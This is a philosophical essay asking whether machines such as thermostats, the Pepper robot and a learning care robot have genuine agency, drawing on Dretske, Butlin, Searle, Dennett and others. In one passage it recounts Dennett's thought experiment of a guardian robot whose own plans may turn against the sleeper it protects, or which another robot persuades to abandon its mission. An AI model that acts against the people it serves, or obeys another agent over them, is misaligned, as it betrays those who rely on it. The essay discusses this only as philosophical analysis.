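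Whether a machine could have beliefs and desires depends on what these are. If having them only requires that ascribing them helps predict the machine's behavior, as in Dennett's intentional stance, many machines already have them. Most defenders of the standard theory also require internal states that really represent things. *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (Longin, 2020) concludes that no AI system qualifies, because the representations in AI systems come from their developers and do not emerge from the systems themselves. This is plausible for Pepper's scripts but less convincing for a system that learns, since its developers write the learning procedure and may not know what the resulting internal states represent.

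### Why learning might matter

The philosopher Fred Dretske accepted that action is behaviour controlled by thought, but he worried that what a thought means might play no part in that control. He gave the example of a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. The words she sings have a meaning, but the glass would have broken whatever they meant. If a belief moves someone's muscles only through its electrical and chemical properties, its meaning might be just as irrelevant. In *It Is What You Think*, Lalor (1997) rejects both this worry and the assumption that a mental state's causal powers depend only on local physical structure.

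Dretske's solution was to ask how a state came to control behaviour, an approach he applied to machines and plants in "Machines, Plants and Animals" (1999). *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) sets out Dretske's conditions. An internal state of the system must correlate with a feature of its surroundings. The system must also learn to behave in a certain way when in that state, and it must learn this partly because of the correlation.

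Butlin's example is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. When red pellets are in view, the bird's visual system enters a certain state. The bird pecks, the pellets taste good, and a connection forms between that state and pecking. If the state had not indicated red pellets, pecking would not have been rewarded and the connection would not have formed. So what the state indicates helps to explain why the bird pecks.

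A thermostat also has an internal state that correlates with the temperature and turns on the heating. But an engineer connected that state to the heating, so the correlation explains why the engineer chose those parts, not anything the thermostat has learned.

Dennett objected that it is unclear why learning should matter, since evolution or design could produce the same connection. One reply is that without the learning requirement, thermostats would be agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin calls this reply unsatisfying, and it will persuade only people who already think that thermostats and plants are not agents. Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, argues more directly that agency requires control and that systems acquire control by learning. But newly hatched turtles crawl to the sea without having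 learned to, so on Dretske's conditions they are not acting.

Butlin thinks the conditions are also too easy to meet in one respect. AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. After each training picture, it received the correct label and adjusted its connections to make that label more likely. It would have developed, for example, internal patterns that correlate with pandas and produce the answer "panda" because of this correlation. AlexNet therefore seems to meet Dretske's conditions, but it isn't trying to achieve anything, and its answers don't even affect which picture it receives next.

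Butlin therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning how far an output helps the system to do well later. Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward, has this feature. In a common version called Q-learning, the system keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s. After each action it adjusts this estimate in the direction of the error:

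R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the action that currently looks best there, and γ is a number, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the robot in the nursing home gets 10 points for delivering a glass and nothing for anything else. All its estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and it corrects each estimate by half the error. The first time it carries a glass from the kitchen to a resident, the error is 10, so its estimate for doing this rises to 5. The next time it goes to the kitchen, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate for going there rises to 2.25. Going to the kitchen has never earned any points. The robot comes to favour the trip because of what the robot can do next, which is why Butlin counts the trip as an action.

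On this view, whether a machine is an agent depends on how it learned as well as how it behaves now. Engineers could train a second robot to copy the first by giving it the correct movement for each situation, much as AlexNet was given the correct labels. The two robots might behave identically, but Butlin would count only the first as an agent, because the second did not learn from the consequences of its actions. The first would remain an agent even if the engineers switched off its learning, since its past learning would still explain its movements.

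Critics of theories that depend on history often appeal to Swampman, an exact replica of a person that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Swampman would walk, talk and reach for food as the person does, but it has never learned anything. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* includes Dretske's theory among those the example threatens. Butlin accepts that Swampman would not be an agent at first.

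This problem arises in practice with robots, because a manufacturer can copy one robot's trained network into a thousand new robots, none of which has learned anything for itself. It would be odd to say that only the original is an agent. But if the copies are agents because their network was once trained in another body, a robot can inherit the learning history that agency requires. It is then harder to explain why a turtle cannot inherit that history through evolution, which was Dennett's point.

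### Agents that keep themselves going

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) criticizes most definitions of an agent for relying on words like "goal" and "action" without explaining them. It proposes three conditions for a minimal kind of agency, using bacteria as the model.

The first is individuality, meaning the system must mark itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a workplace only because someone finds it useful to group them together. If an agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer, also an agent, would need another observer, and so on without end. A cell avoids this problem by producing its own membrane.

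Interactional asymmetry means that the system must be a source of activity. This can't just mean supplying the energy, because a gliding bird uses the wind's. Measuring which side has more influence does not work either, since someone who dives off a cliff and someone who slips off it fall in much the same way. Barandiaran and colleagues' answer is that an agent sometimes changes the conditions under which it and its surroundings affect each other. In simplified notation, the state of the system, S, and the state of its environment, E, each change in a way that depends on both:

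dS/dt = F(S, E) and dE/dt = G(S, E)

But the system can also alter some condition p of this exchange, so that Δp = H(S). The diver does this by pushing off from the rock, and then falls under gravity.

Normativity means that the system must regulate its activity by its own norms, so that something counts as success or failure for it. A planet doesn't meet this condition, because it can't fail to obey the law of gravity. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease come from that person but aren't directed at anything. When a cat warms her kitten, the kitten gets something it needs, but the cat regulates the temperature. A bacterium that swims towards its food meets all three conditions.

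Barandiaran and colleagues trace these conditions to a single kind of organisation, a network of processes that depend on one another and would run down if separated. Such a network is an agent when it adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings in ways that help keep it going. What counts as good or bad for it depends on what it needs to continue.

They conclude that a system which only optimises a function fixed by someone else is not a model of agency. This seems to exclude the water-carrying robot, since its parts will last equally well whether or not it earns points. But they do not exclude machines in general, because they say that being alive is sufficient for agency but not necessary. A self-sustaining network could also consist of habits or patterns of brain activity.

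Other philosophers have interpreted this account in opposite ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads it as requiring metabolism and concludes that artificial systems cannot have even minimal agency. This reading is stricter than the original. Longin argues that all AI systems already qualify, since they are distinct from their surroundings, use computing resources to affect them, and pursue programmed goals. But this weakens the conditions, and Barandiaran and colleagues say that a programmed goal is not enough.

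Agents sometimes do things that destroy them, which is a problem for Barandiaran and colleagues' account. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, so if stinging is an action, it is not because it keeps the bee going. One could answer that the sting protects the colony, or that a hunger striker sustains a way of life and not a body. Their account does allow for social and psychological norms. But the more kinds of self-maintenance they accept, the fewer machines they can exclude. For example, while the water-carrying robot is still learning, its habit of visiting the kitchen lasts only because the visits keep leading to reward. They suggest that robots might gain agency through self-sustaining habits, though they do not say that a habit this simple would be enough.

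### Must an agent be alive?

Some of the theorists they draw on restrict this kind of self-maintenance to living things. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, describe a common view that organisms are agents because the way their parts work together gives them a special power over themselves. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued that an artefact gets its identity from people, whereas an organism's identity is its own. An organism has to keep doing things to exist, so continuing to exist is a goal that nobody had to give it. A robot can stand in a cupboard for a year and work again when someone charges it, but a mouse dies if its metabolism stops for an hour.

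Barandiaran (2025) argues in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* that a form of causation found only in agents arises in self-maintaining systems that stay far from equilibrium, the state matter settles into when no energy flows through it. On this view, the difference between organisms and most robots is physical, so it does not rest on a preference for living things.

Kohn has a different reason for holding that only living things are selves. As Aronsson and Holm explain, Kohn thinks selves arise from a process, unique to life, that involves absence, the future, growth and the ability to be confused. On this view, Pepper would be a "thing", however well it conversed. But some of these features do not obviously require life. A robot could mistake a coat on a chair for a resident, offer it water and later learn to tell the difference, much as a bear in Takikawa might eventually learn that the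 robotic wolf is not a wolf. Kohn would need to explain why the bear's mistake counts as confusion but the robot's does not.

Self-maintenance offers an explanation of what life contributes to agency, but it doesn't show that only living things can be agents. Engineers might one day build a machine that has to keep rebuilding itself to exist. Someone who still denied that it was an agent would have to say what else life contributes. They could instead count the machine as alive and keep the rule that agents must be living things, but they would then have to accept that a machine can be a living agent.

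### Agency at a chosen level of description

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders define an agent as something interactive, autonomous and adaptable. It is interactive if it and its surroundings can act on each other, autonomous if it can change its state without directly responding to something outside it, and adaptable if its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state. An agent in this sense needs neither a mind nor a metabolism. Floridi and Sanders wanted to discuss the good and harm that artificial agents do without first settling whether these agents have minds.

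Whether something meets these conditions depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer chooses to observe. Someone who sees only a learning program's moves in a game will find that it changes how it plays, so at this level the program is adaptable. If they can also see the code, they will find that the program follows a fixed rule for updating itself, so at this level it is not adaptable and therefore not an agent.

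This is hard to accept, because reading a program's code does not change the program. By the same reasoning, a neuroscientist who knew the rules by which brain cells change their connections could say that people are not adaptable. Floridi and Sanders can answer that every description is made at some level of abstraction, and some critics argue that the other accounts also depend on a choice of frame.

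Their approach is close to how computer scientists use the word. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from that field. The broadest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, covers anything we can view as sensing and acting on its environment, which would include a thermostat. Stan Franklin and Art Graesser say an autonomous agent pursues "its own agenda", while Michael Wooldridge says agents act to meet "their design objectives". So computer scientists also differ over whether an agent's goals have to be its own.

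### Whose goals are they?

A goal can be a person's own even if something else produced it. Evolution gave people a desire for food and company, and their upbringing gave them many other desires. If a goal belonged only to whoever or whatever produced it, nobody would have any goals of their own. People who deny that machines can be agents often say that a machine's goals really belong to its makers or users. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room at 20 degrees because someone wants it that warm. But the fact that a machine got its goals from people doesn't by itself show that those goals aren't also the machine's.

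The fact that an engineer has a goal does not prevent a robot from having it too. Unlike evolution, engineers want things, but so do breeders and parents. Shepherds bred collies to herd sheep because they wanted their sheep herded, yet a collie circling a flock is pursuing something itself. A woman whose parents raised her to be a violinist may now want to play as much as they ever wanted her to.

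People can question the goals they received, but not every agent needs this ability. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people have desires about their desires, as when a smoker wants not to want a cigarette, and he used this to distinguish persons from other agents.

What the goal does inside the machine is more relevant. Pepper's makers wanted it to be good company. Pepper may choose a line to suit a sad face, but if its scripts are fixed, it will keep using that line however often it fails to cheer anyone up. The makers' goal then plays no part in correcting the robot's behaviour. In the water-carrying robot, reward does correct behaviour. Engineers chose the reward, much as evolution made certain foods taste good to birds, but nobody told the robot to go to the kitchen. Butlin points out that all real forms of learning come from either natural selection or design, so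 a machine is not disqualified just because its way of learning was designed.

Barandiaran and colleagues could still object that the reward makes no difference to whether the robot survives. This objection does not depend on where the goal came from. It would still apply if the reward function had arisen by accident, and it would not apply to a self-sustaining machine that engineers had designed in every detail.

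Biologists face a version of the same problem. In *The Ontology of Organismic Agency*, Desmond and Huneman ask whether explanations that appeal to an organism's agency could be replaced by ones that do not mention it. Natural selection may explain why an animal has its goals, but that explanation does not show that the animal lacks goals.

### Three machines and five accounts

Applied to the three machines, the accounts give these answers:

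| Account | Thermostat | Pepper with fixed scripts | Robot that learns to bring water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard theory | No, unless useful predictions are enough for belief and desire | No, with the same exception | Depends on whether its learned states are beliefs and desires |
| Dretske's view, with Butlin's addition | No, because it has not learned | No, because it has not learned | Yes |
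| Minimal agency | No, because its norm comes from outside | No, because its norms come from outside | No, unless its activity sustains an organisation of its own |
| Only living things | No | No | No |
| Floridi and Sanders | No, because it only responds to the temperature | No, because its rules do not change | Yes, unless the description includes its learning rule |

The accounts largely agree about the thermostat and Pepper, although both would count as agents under Russell and Norvig's definition. The robot that learns is the contested case, and part of the dispute is only about the word "agent". Butlin and Barandiaran could agree that the robot changes its route to get more reward, and that its wheels and circuits do not depend on the reward. Much of their disagreement would disappear if they replaced the word with "learns from consequences" or "sustains itself". Similarly, if the engineers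 switched off the robot's learning, it would no longer be adaptable in Floridi and Sanders's sense but Butlin would still call it an agent, even if they all agreed about what the robot does. Longin's proposal to treat agency as a matter of degree, with different criteria at different points on a scale, would avoid some of these disputes.

Other questions are about facts. Investigators could find out whether a particular Pepper only replays scripts or also learns from its conversations, and whether the water-carrying robot has an internal state that represents the resident and helps steer the robot to them. Whether something that is not alive could keep rebuilding itself is partly a question for engineers. The answers could change some entries in the table even if everyone kept the same definition of "agent".

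Butlin thinks that a history of learning from feedback can create a standard by which a robot's own behaviour succeeds or fails. Barandiaran and colleagues think that a standard people have imposed from outside is not the robot's own. Suppose a robot takes a glass of water to an empty chair. Even if both sides agreed on the meaning of "agency" and on every circuit and past reward, they could still disagree about whether the robot has failed at something it was trying to do or has only failed to do what people wanted.

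## Is there a fact about agency apart from any observer?

Butlin and Barandiaran might disagree about whether the robot at the empty chair has failed, but both would assume that there is a right answer. Either the robot was trying to bring someone water or it was not, whatever the people watching it think. The distinction between attributed and inherent agency depends on this assumption, which several philosophers and computer scientists have questioned.

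### Thirsty people and thirsty lawns

The philosopher John Searle defended the assumption for minds in terms of intentionality, which in philosophy means being about something. Beliefs and desires have it, as well as intentions. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he compared three remarks: that he is thirsty, that his lawn is thirsty, and that a certain French sentence means "I am very thirsty".

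Searle's thirst is intrinsic, because he would want a drink even if nobody described him as wanting one. The French sentence also has a real meaning, but a derived one, because it depends entirely on how French speakers use the sentence. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality*, Searle thinks all linguistic meaning derives in this way from the mind, whose intentionality is biologically more basic. The lawn doesn't want anything, and calling it thirsty is only a manner of speaking, which Searle calls as-if intentionality.

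People talk about machines in the same way. Murphy (2014) quotes Searle's examples of a thermostat that "perceives" changes in temperature and a carburettor that "knows" when to enrich the mixture, but treats as-if and derived intentionality as the same thing. The two differ in a social robot. If Pepper announces that its battery is low, the words have a derived meaning and may be true. A caregiver who says that Pepper is worried about its battery is talking as if it had a worry, and on Searle's view it has none.

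Searle's best-known reason for thinking that programming cannot give a machine real desires is the Chinese room. He imagines following a program's instructions for answering questions in Chinese, a language he does not know. His answers might satisfy the Chinese speakers outside the room, but he would not understand a word. Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, a presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, summarises what he thinks follows. Applied to desires, the argument has these steps:

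1. A program consists only of formal rules for manipulating symbols.
2. Someone can follow such rules without understanding what the symbols mean.
3. Following the rules is therefore not enough to give the symbols a meaning for whoever, or whatever, follows them.
4. Desires do have a meaning for those who have them. Thirst, for example, is a desire for drink.
5. Running a program is therefore not enough to give a machine desires.

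Users may still read a robot's internal symbols as "resident" or "glass of water", but on this view the meaning comes from the users.

The conclusion concerns only what a program can do by itself, and a robot also has cameras and wheels. Searle answered in 1980 that a camera would only send more symbols into the room. He still thought a machine could have a mind, because brains produce minds through their causal powers and a machine with equivalent powers would have one too. The argument also has little bearing on agency that doesn't need beliefs and desires, such as the spider's.

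Searle later decided that he had conceded too much, because even whether something runs a program depends on an observer. Computer scientists define computation in terms of symbols such as 0 and 1, and engineers can use voltages, cogs or water pipes to stand for them. Searle argues that if anything can stand for a symbol, the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matches the program's structure. He grants that a stricter definition, based on how a machine's states cause one another, could probably exclude the wall. But someone would still have to treat the physical states as symbols, whereas a heart pumps blood whatever anyone says about it. Preston reconstructs Searle's argument as saying that computation depends on an observer but the content of a mental state does not, so computation alone can never produce that content.

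Even if this is right, it does not make a robot's agency observer-relative. Searle contrasts computers with thermostats and carburettors, which people define by their physical effects. It is a physical fact that a thermostat brings a cold room back to 20 degrees, just as it is a physical fact that a heart pumps blood. The water-carrying robot would also change its route after a failed delivery even if nobody regarded the voltages in its circuits as symbols. If adjusting its behaviour in this way is enough for agency, the robot has agency without an observer. Searle could say that the robot only behaves as if it were trying, but he would need a reason that did not depend on who assigns the symbols.

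### All there is to being a believer

Dennett rejects Searle's distinction between real and as-if desires. In 1971 he left open whether a system that people can predict from the intentional stance really has beliefs and desires. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) argues that anything whose behaviour people can reliably and abundantly predict from that stance is a believer in the fullest sense, and that there is nothing more to being one. Since taking the stance means treating something as a rational agent, the same reasoning would apply to being an agent of the kind that acts on beliefs and desires.

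The intentional stance works, at least a little, even on clams and lightning. A clam that "believes" there is danger will keep its shell closed until it is "convinced" that the danger has passed. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning wants to find the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path. Searle would call the talk about lightning a metaphor. Dennett thinks that trying to separate the real believers from the as-if ones would never end unless someone settled the matter by decree.

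Dennett still needs to exclude some things, such as a lectern in a lecture hall, which behaves exactly as it would if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. He excludes it because the intentional stance doesn't help people predict its behaviour any better than they already could. They knew that the lectern would do nothing, and they chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

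This answer seems to make belief depend on how clever the observer is. A child may need to think about what a thermostat wants, while an engineer does not. The philosopher Robert Nozick illustrated the problem with imaginary Martians, to whom people are as simple as thermostats are to engineers. They can predict everything on Wall Street by calculating the movements of particles, so they never need the intentional stance. It would be odd if people stopped having beliefs when such Martians observed them.

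Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a real regularity. Suppose a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors. The Martians can predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials. But the market would have carried on in much the same way if he had placed the order with different movements, or if a different broker had placed it. The Martians would not see what all these possible events have in common. Dennett says people are free to take the intentional stance or not, but how well it would work if they took it is an objective fact.

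*True Believers* also explains why thermostats seem so unlike people. An engineer could connect an ordinary thermostat's control mechanism to a water tank or a train, and its one "belief" would then be about water level or speed. Dennett imagines adding an eye that recognises shivering people, enough knowledge of geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy fuel. Each addition makes it harder to move the device to another job without changing its internal organisation, so its states become more definitely about the room's temperature. There is no moment at which real representation begins. A robot could therefore have beliefs and desires in a thin sense, and gain richer ones as it became connected to its surroundings in more ways.

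In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes a stricter condition. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. Saying that the animal wants food captures something those cases have in common. One simple mechanism explains everything a basic thermostat does, so saying what the thermostat wants adds nothing. This condition gives Dennett's side a better reply to the clever engineer, because the number of mechanisms that contribute to a pattern of behaviour does not depend on how much anyone knows about them.

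### When is a pattern real?

Dennett's reply to Nozick relies on the idea that a regularity can be real even if it never appears in physics. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) tries to make this idea precise with pictures of 900 black or white dots, in ten rows of 90. A program printed each row as ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, which makes five black bars. It then added random errors, a few in some pictures and many in others.

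Sending such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, one for each dot's colour. If only nine dots are wrong, it is much shorter to send the rule for the bars and a list of exceptions. The list takes about 90 bits, since ten are enough to locate each exception. With a quarter of the dots wrong, a plain list of exceptions would take more than 900 bits, though a more efficient code could still send the picture in about 730. Once half the dots are wrong at random, knowing about the bars does not help.

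Dennett's criterion is that a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone can find it. A pattern must be recognisable in principle, but it does not need an actual observer. Creatures with different eyes or interests might notice patterns that people miss, and those patterns would have been there before anyone noticed them.

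Dennett gets from dots to agents with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it was, and any other cell will be off. This is the grid's only rule, but in principle someone could arrange its cells into a computer that plays chess. Predicting the computer's next move from the rule would mean following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who realised that it was playing chess could predict the move by looking for a good one, with far less calculation.

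The test also applies to things other than minds. Wallace (2024) uses real patterns to explain how physicists can describe the same stuff as particles at one scale and as a continuous fluid at another, though he thinks real patterns are only part of the explanation.

Some interpretations are better than others. Astrologers also see patterns in people's lives, but as Dennett remarks, nobody has got rich by betting on them. If a caregiver predicts that Pepper will sulk after an insult and it carries on as usual, her interpretation has failed, however many of her colleagues share it. Dennett therefore disagrees with Richard Rorty, who, as Dennett reads him, thinks the pattern exists only for the people who see it.

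Dennett is an unusual kind of realist. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought beliefs are real only if the brain has matching structures, but Dennett thinks the pattern in behaviour could be real without them. He also allows that the same behaviour could contain two conflicting patterns. Suppose Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella differently and bet on what she will do. They mostly agree but sometimes make different predictions, and each treats their own mistakes as noise. If both do well in the long run and neither could use their mistakes to improve, Dennett says no deeper fact makes one of them right about what Ella believes.

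Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett finds this too reassuring, because 0 °C and 32 °F never lead to different predictions, while two interpreters, Brown and Jones, may disagree about something as serious as whether Ella will kill herself. Fodor's followers will say that one of them must have misunderstood her. Dennett's view that neither need be wrong is hardest to accept in cases like this, since what she really intended seems to matter greatly. But he allows for such ties only where the evidence about her behaviour as a whole is evenly balanced, and he thinks they are rare with anything as complicated as a person.

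### Are human purposes borrowed too?

Searle can grant that a robot's behaviour contains real patterns and still insist that its purposes are derived from its makers. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, agrees that they are, but argues that human purposes are derived in the same way. Nanay (2006) calls this strategy surprising because defenders of machine minds usually try to show that a machine's intentionality is not derived.

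Dennett starts with the device in an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. Between 1966 and 1984, Panama issued coins that trigger the device just as quarters do. If someone moves the device to Panama to accept those coins, the state that used to mean "quarter" will mean "quarter-balboa", and an American quarter will count as a fake, even though nothing inside the device has changed. Searle and Fodor can accept all this, because a coin detector has no meanings of its own.

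Suppose someone wants to sleep until the year 2401 and builds a robot to protect their capsule. The robot must find energy, avoid danger and decide whether to cooperate with other robots, all without help. It forms its own plans, some of which may be bad for the sleeper, and another robot might persuade it to give up its mission. This example is harder for anyone who holds that artefacts have only derived purposes, because they must say that the robot never really decides anything.

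But Dennett argues that people are in the same position as the robot. He borrows Richard Dawkins's description of organisms as "survival machines" that natural selection built to preserve their genes. People often care about things that don't help preserve their genes, just as the robot may pursue projects that don't help the sleeper. If having a designer makes the robot's purposes derived, then human purposes are derived too, and nobody has the original kind that Searle attributes to people.

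Dennett himself raises the objection that genes do not want anything, so it is unclear how human desires could get their meaning from them. He answers that natural selection can favour a design for a reason without anyone having that reason in mind. For example, it favoured hearts because they circulate blood, not because of the sound they make. He thinks this is enough to establish what a heart is for, and that similar reasoning can establish what an animal's internal states are about. Where two accounts of what something is for are equally well supported, he thinks there is no further fact to find.

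Searle's supporters can reply that "derived" has two meanings. A French sentence always depends on its users for its meaning, which it would lose if they all agreed to use the words differently. A thirsty man owes his thirst to evolution, but he would go on wanting water whatever happened to his genes. This distinction seems right, but the robot with the capsule is more like the man than the sentence. If the sleeper died in the year 2200 and the robot didn't detect it, the robot would go on looking for energy as before. Searle therefore needs some other reason to deny that the robot has purposes of its own, such as the Chinese room argument.

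### Four choices in a reference frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, describe the observer's role differently in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They approach agency through reinforcement learning, the method that trained the water-carrying robot. They start from Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for minimal agency, which they treat as four, and argue that applying any of them requires first making a choice. Together these choices form a reference frame.

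The investigator first has to decide where the system ends. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person feeling their way with a stick, where the stick could count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. With a learning program, the boundary could enclose the whole neural network or only its last few layers, and the choice can change which behaviour counts as best for the "agent" inside it.

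The system must also be the source of its own actions. A bird is the source of its wingbeats, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. An investigator needs a causal model to establish this. Abel and colleagues cite work by Zachary Kenton and others in which the same system contains an agent under one choice of variables but not under another.

Goals are harder still, because an observer can find one in almost anything. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees could have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. Abel and colleagues point to a mathematical result that any behaviour can be interpreted as pursuing some goal. Separating meaningful goals from silly ones therefore requires some extra principle, such as a preference for simple or useful explanations.

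The last choice concerns adaptation. Suppose a robot follows a fixed policy, turning left at a red door and right at a blue one. It could count as adaptive because its behaviour changes with what it sees, or as not adaptive because it always does the same thing at the same door. Floridi and Sanders reached a similar result by changing which features an observer looks at.

Since a system has agency only if it meets all four conditions, Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame. They call the choice of frame "arbitrary". They acknowledge that their argument is purely philosophical and lacks both a proof and an exact definition of a frame.

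### From "relative to a frame" to "no fact"

Many objective quantities are relative to a frame of reference. Someone walking forward at 5 kilometres an hour inside a train travelling at 100 is moving at 5 kilometres an hour relative to the train and 105 relative to the ground. Both figures are correct, and 50 would be wrong in either frame. A frame does not need an observer, since two asteroids had a velocity relative to each other long before anyone could measure it.

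Agency could work in the same way. A careful investigator would say that a robot is an agent relative to a given boundary, set of variables, test for goals and test for adaptation. Once these were fixed, whether the robot met the conditions would depend on the robot. Abel and colleagues do not deny this. They claim that agency has to be measured relative to something, which does not by itself show that there is nothing to measure.

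The comparison with velocity also exposes a gap in their case. Physicists know how to convert a velocity from one frame to another, and they know which quantities stay the same. At everyday speeds, all observers agree how fast two trains are approaching each other. Nobody has worked out the equivalent for agency. Without it, we can't tell whether "the robot is an agent" and "the robot is not an agent" are compatible descriptions, like 5 and 105 kilometres an hour, or contradict each other.

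The four choices also differ from one another more than the shared word "frame" suggests. Choosing a boundary often means choosing which system to ask about. Suppose the water-carrying robot's learning program runs on a computer in the basement. The body upstairs only obeys radio signals, but the body and computer together learn from their failures. Both descriptions can be true because they are about different systems. Similarly, a teleoperated robot may not be an agent even though the robot and its operator together plainly include one.

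The facts also constrain the choice of variables. A model of the falling wall that left out the wrecking ball would lead to a wrong prediction of what would happen if the crane driver stopped. However, whether a fixed policy counts as adaptive depends mostly on how we define "adaptive", since both sides can agree about what the robot does at every door.

The threat to inherent agency is most serious when it comes to goals. If a goal is meaningful only because somebody finds it useful to mention, then whether a system has agency depends partly on an observer's interests. But Abel and colleagues do not show that every principle for choosing goals is equally good. Dennett's test of predictive power already excludes the rock's goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock, and Bennett's condition would exclude more. An investigator could also check whether a verdict stays the same when the frame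 changes. A bird that returns to its nest by several routes will count as pursuing a goal under a wide range of sensible principles, while a rock will count as pursuing one under very few.

In a footnote to *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object that Abel and colleagues make agency a property of perspective and not of the system, so that it could no longer be an objective feature. This objection would be good if the choice of frame were arbitrary in every respect, but it doesn't follow just from agency being relative to a frame. A train's velocity is also relative to a frame, and it is still an objective feature of the train. Kagan and colleagues propose a test based on how a system processes information, and they face some of the same choices in applying it. They acknowledge that the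 boundary between a system and its surroundings is often fuzzy, especially where one system operates inside another.

### What will the robot do next?

People can predict a robot's behavior accurately without knowing why it behaves that way or whether their predictions will keep coming true. Suppose a robot in the nursing home goes to the lounge every afternoon, where the residents gather and where its charging station is. One caregiver thinks it seeks company and another thinks it seeks power, and both have predicted its movements perfectly for a year. If the manager moves the charging station to the cellar, the first caregiver will expect the robot to keep going to the lounge, and the second will expect it to go to the cellar.

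People who ask about a robot's goals usually want to know how it will behave when circumstances change. The intentional stance alone is not enough to predict this. If the stance has worked for predicting the robot's behavior in the lounge, people can't know whether it will also work in the cellar unless they have some idea of what inside the robot made it work.

Defenders of the stance can require an interpretation to make correct predictions in new situations as well as familiar ones. This fits Dennett's demand that the predictions be reliable, and on that standard at least one of the caregivers is wrong. But finding out which before anyone moves the charging station would require looking at how the robot chooses its route. Dennett is confident that the stance picks out a real pattern in behaviour, but he treats the machinery that produces the behaviour as a separate question for research.

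What the robot would do if its charger moved does not depend on any observer's stance. The caregivers' choice of frame for calling it an agent does not change whether it goes to the lounge, goes to the cellar or gets stuck on the stairs.

### What is left of the distinction

The distinction between attributed and inherent agency is strongest on Searle's view, because whether a machine wants anything depends on what goes on inside it. Everyone in the nursing home could treat Pepper as an agent and predict its behaviour perfectly, yet be wrong that it is one. A machine with the right causal powers could also want things even if nobody treated it as an agent.

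Dennett makes agency less independent of observers, but still more independent than people sometimes suppose. Attributing beliefs and desires to a robot does not give it any, and a robot nobody has thought of as an agent may already behave in ways that the intentional stance would predict very well. Eriko's expectation that Pepper would answer her passed this test of prediction, at least for ten minutes. Dennett denies that there is any further fact about whether a robot that fully passes the test is *really* an agent or only behaves like one.

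For Abel and colleagues, the distinction between attributed and inherent agency holds once someone names the frame of reference. Suppose a caregiver says that Pepper learns from its conversations, but Pepper only replays scripts. The caregiver is wrong in any frame that counts learning as a lasting change in how the robot responds. But "Pepper has inherent agency" would be incomplete without a frame, just as "the train is moving at 100 kilometres an hour" would be if the speaker could not say relative to what.

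The three views differ most over two robots that would behave alike in every possible situation but have different machinery. Abel and colleagues would need to know the frame before judging whether either robot is an agent. Searle could say that one robot wants to bring the water and the other does not, although nobody could discover this by watching them. Dennett would say that there is no such hidden difference, because the robots would behave alike in every situation.

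## Does the problem of other minds rule out a test?

If two robots behaved alike in every situation, nobody could tell by watching them that one wanted to bring the water and the other did not. Philosophers have long worried that people are in much the same position with one another, because nobody can observe another person's thoughts, only what that person says and does. The problem of other minds is how anyone can know that other people have thoughts at all. Avramides (2023), in *Notes to Other Minds*, quotes Descartes asking whether he sees more than hats and coats that could conceal machines.

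Aronsson and Holm appeal to the problem of other minds when they say that nobody can be sure where inherent agency is present. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* distinguishes two doubts. A thin doubt is about what someone else is thinking or feeling, as when we wonder whether a friend is angry. A thick doubt is about whether anyone else has a mind or whether they are all automatons. No experiment could remove the thick doubt, because a sceptic can always say that an automaton would have produced the same result. This is as true of people as of robots, yet psychologists can still find out whether a baby is reaching for a toy or only waving an arm. A test of agency in robots could also be useful without providing certainty. It is less clear whether people's reasons for believing in one another's minds also apply to robots.

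### Reasoning from one's own case

John Stuart Mill gave the best-known answer in 1865. He knew from his own case that his body produced feelings, which in turn produced actions and other outward signs. Other people had bodies like his and showed the same signs, so he concluded that they had feelings too. Philosophers call this the argument from analogy.

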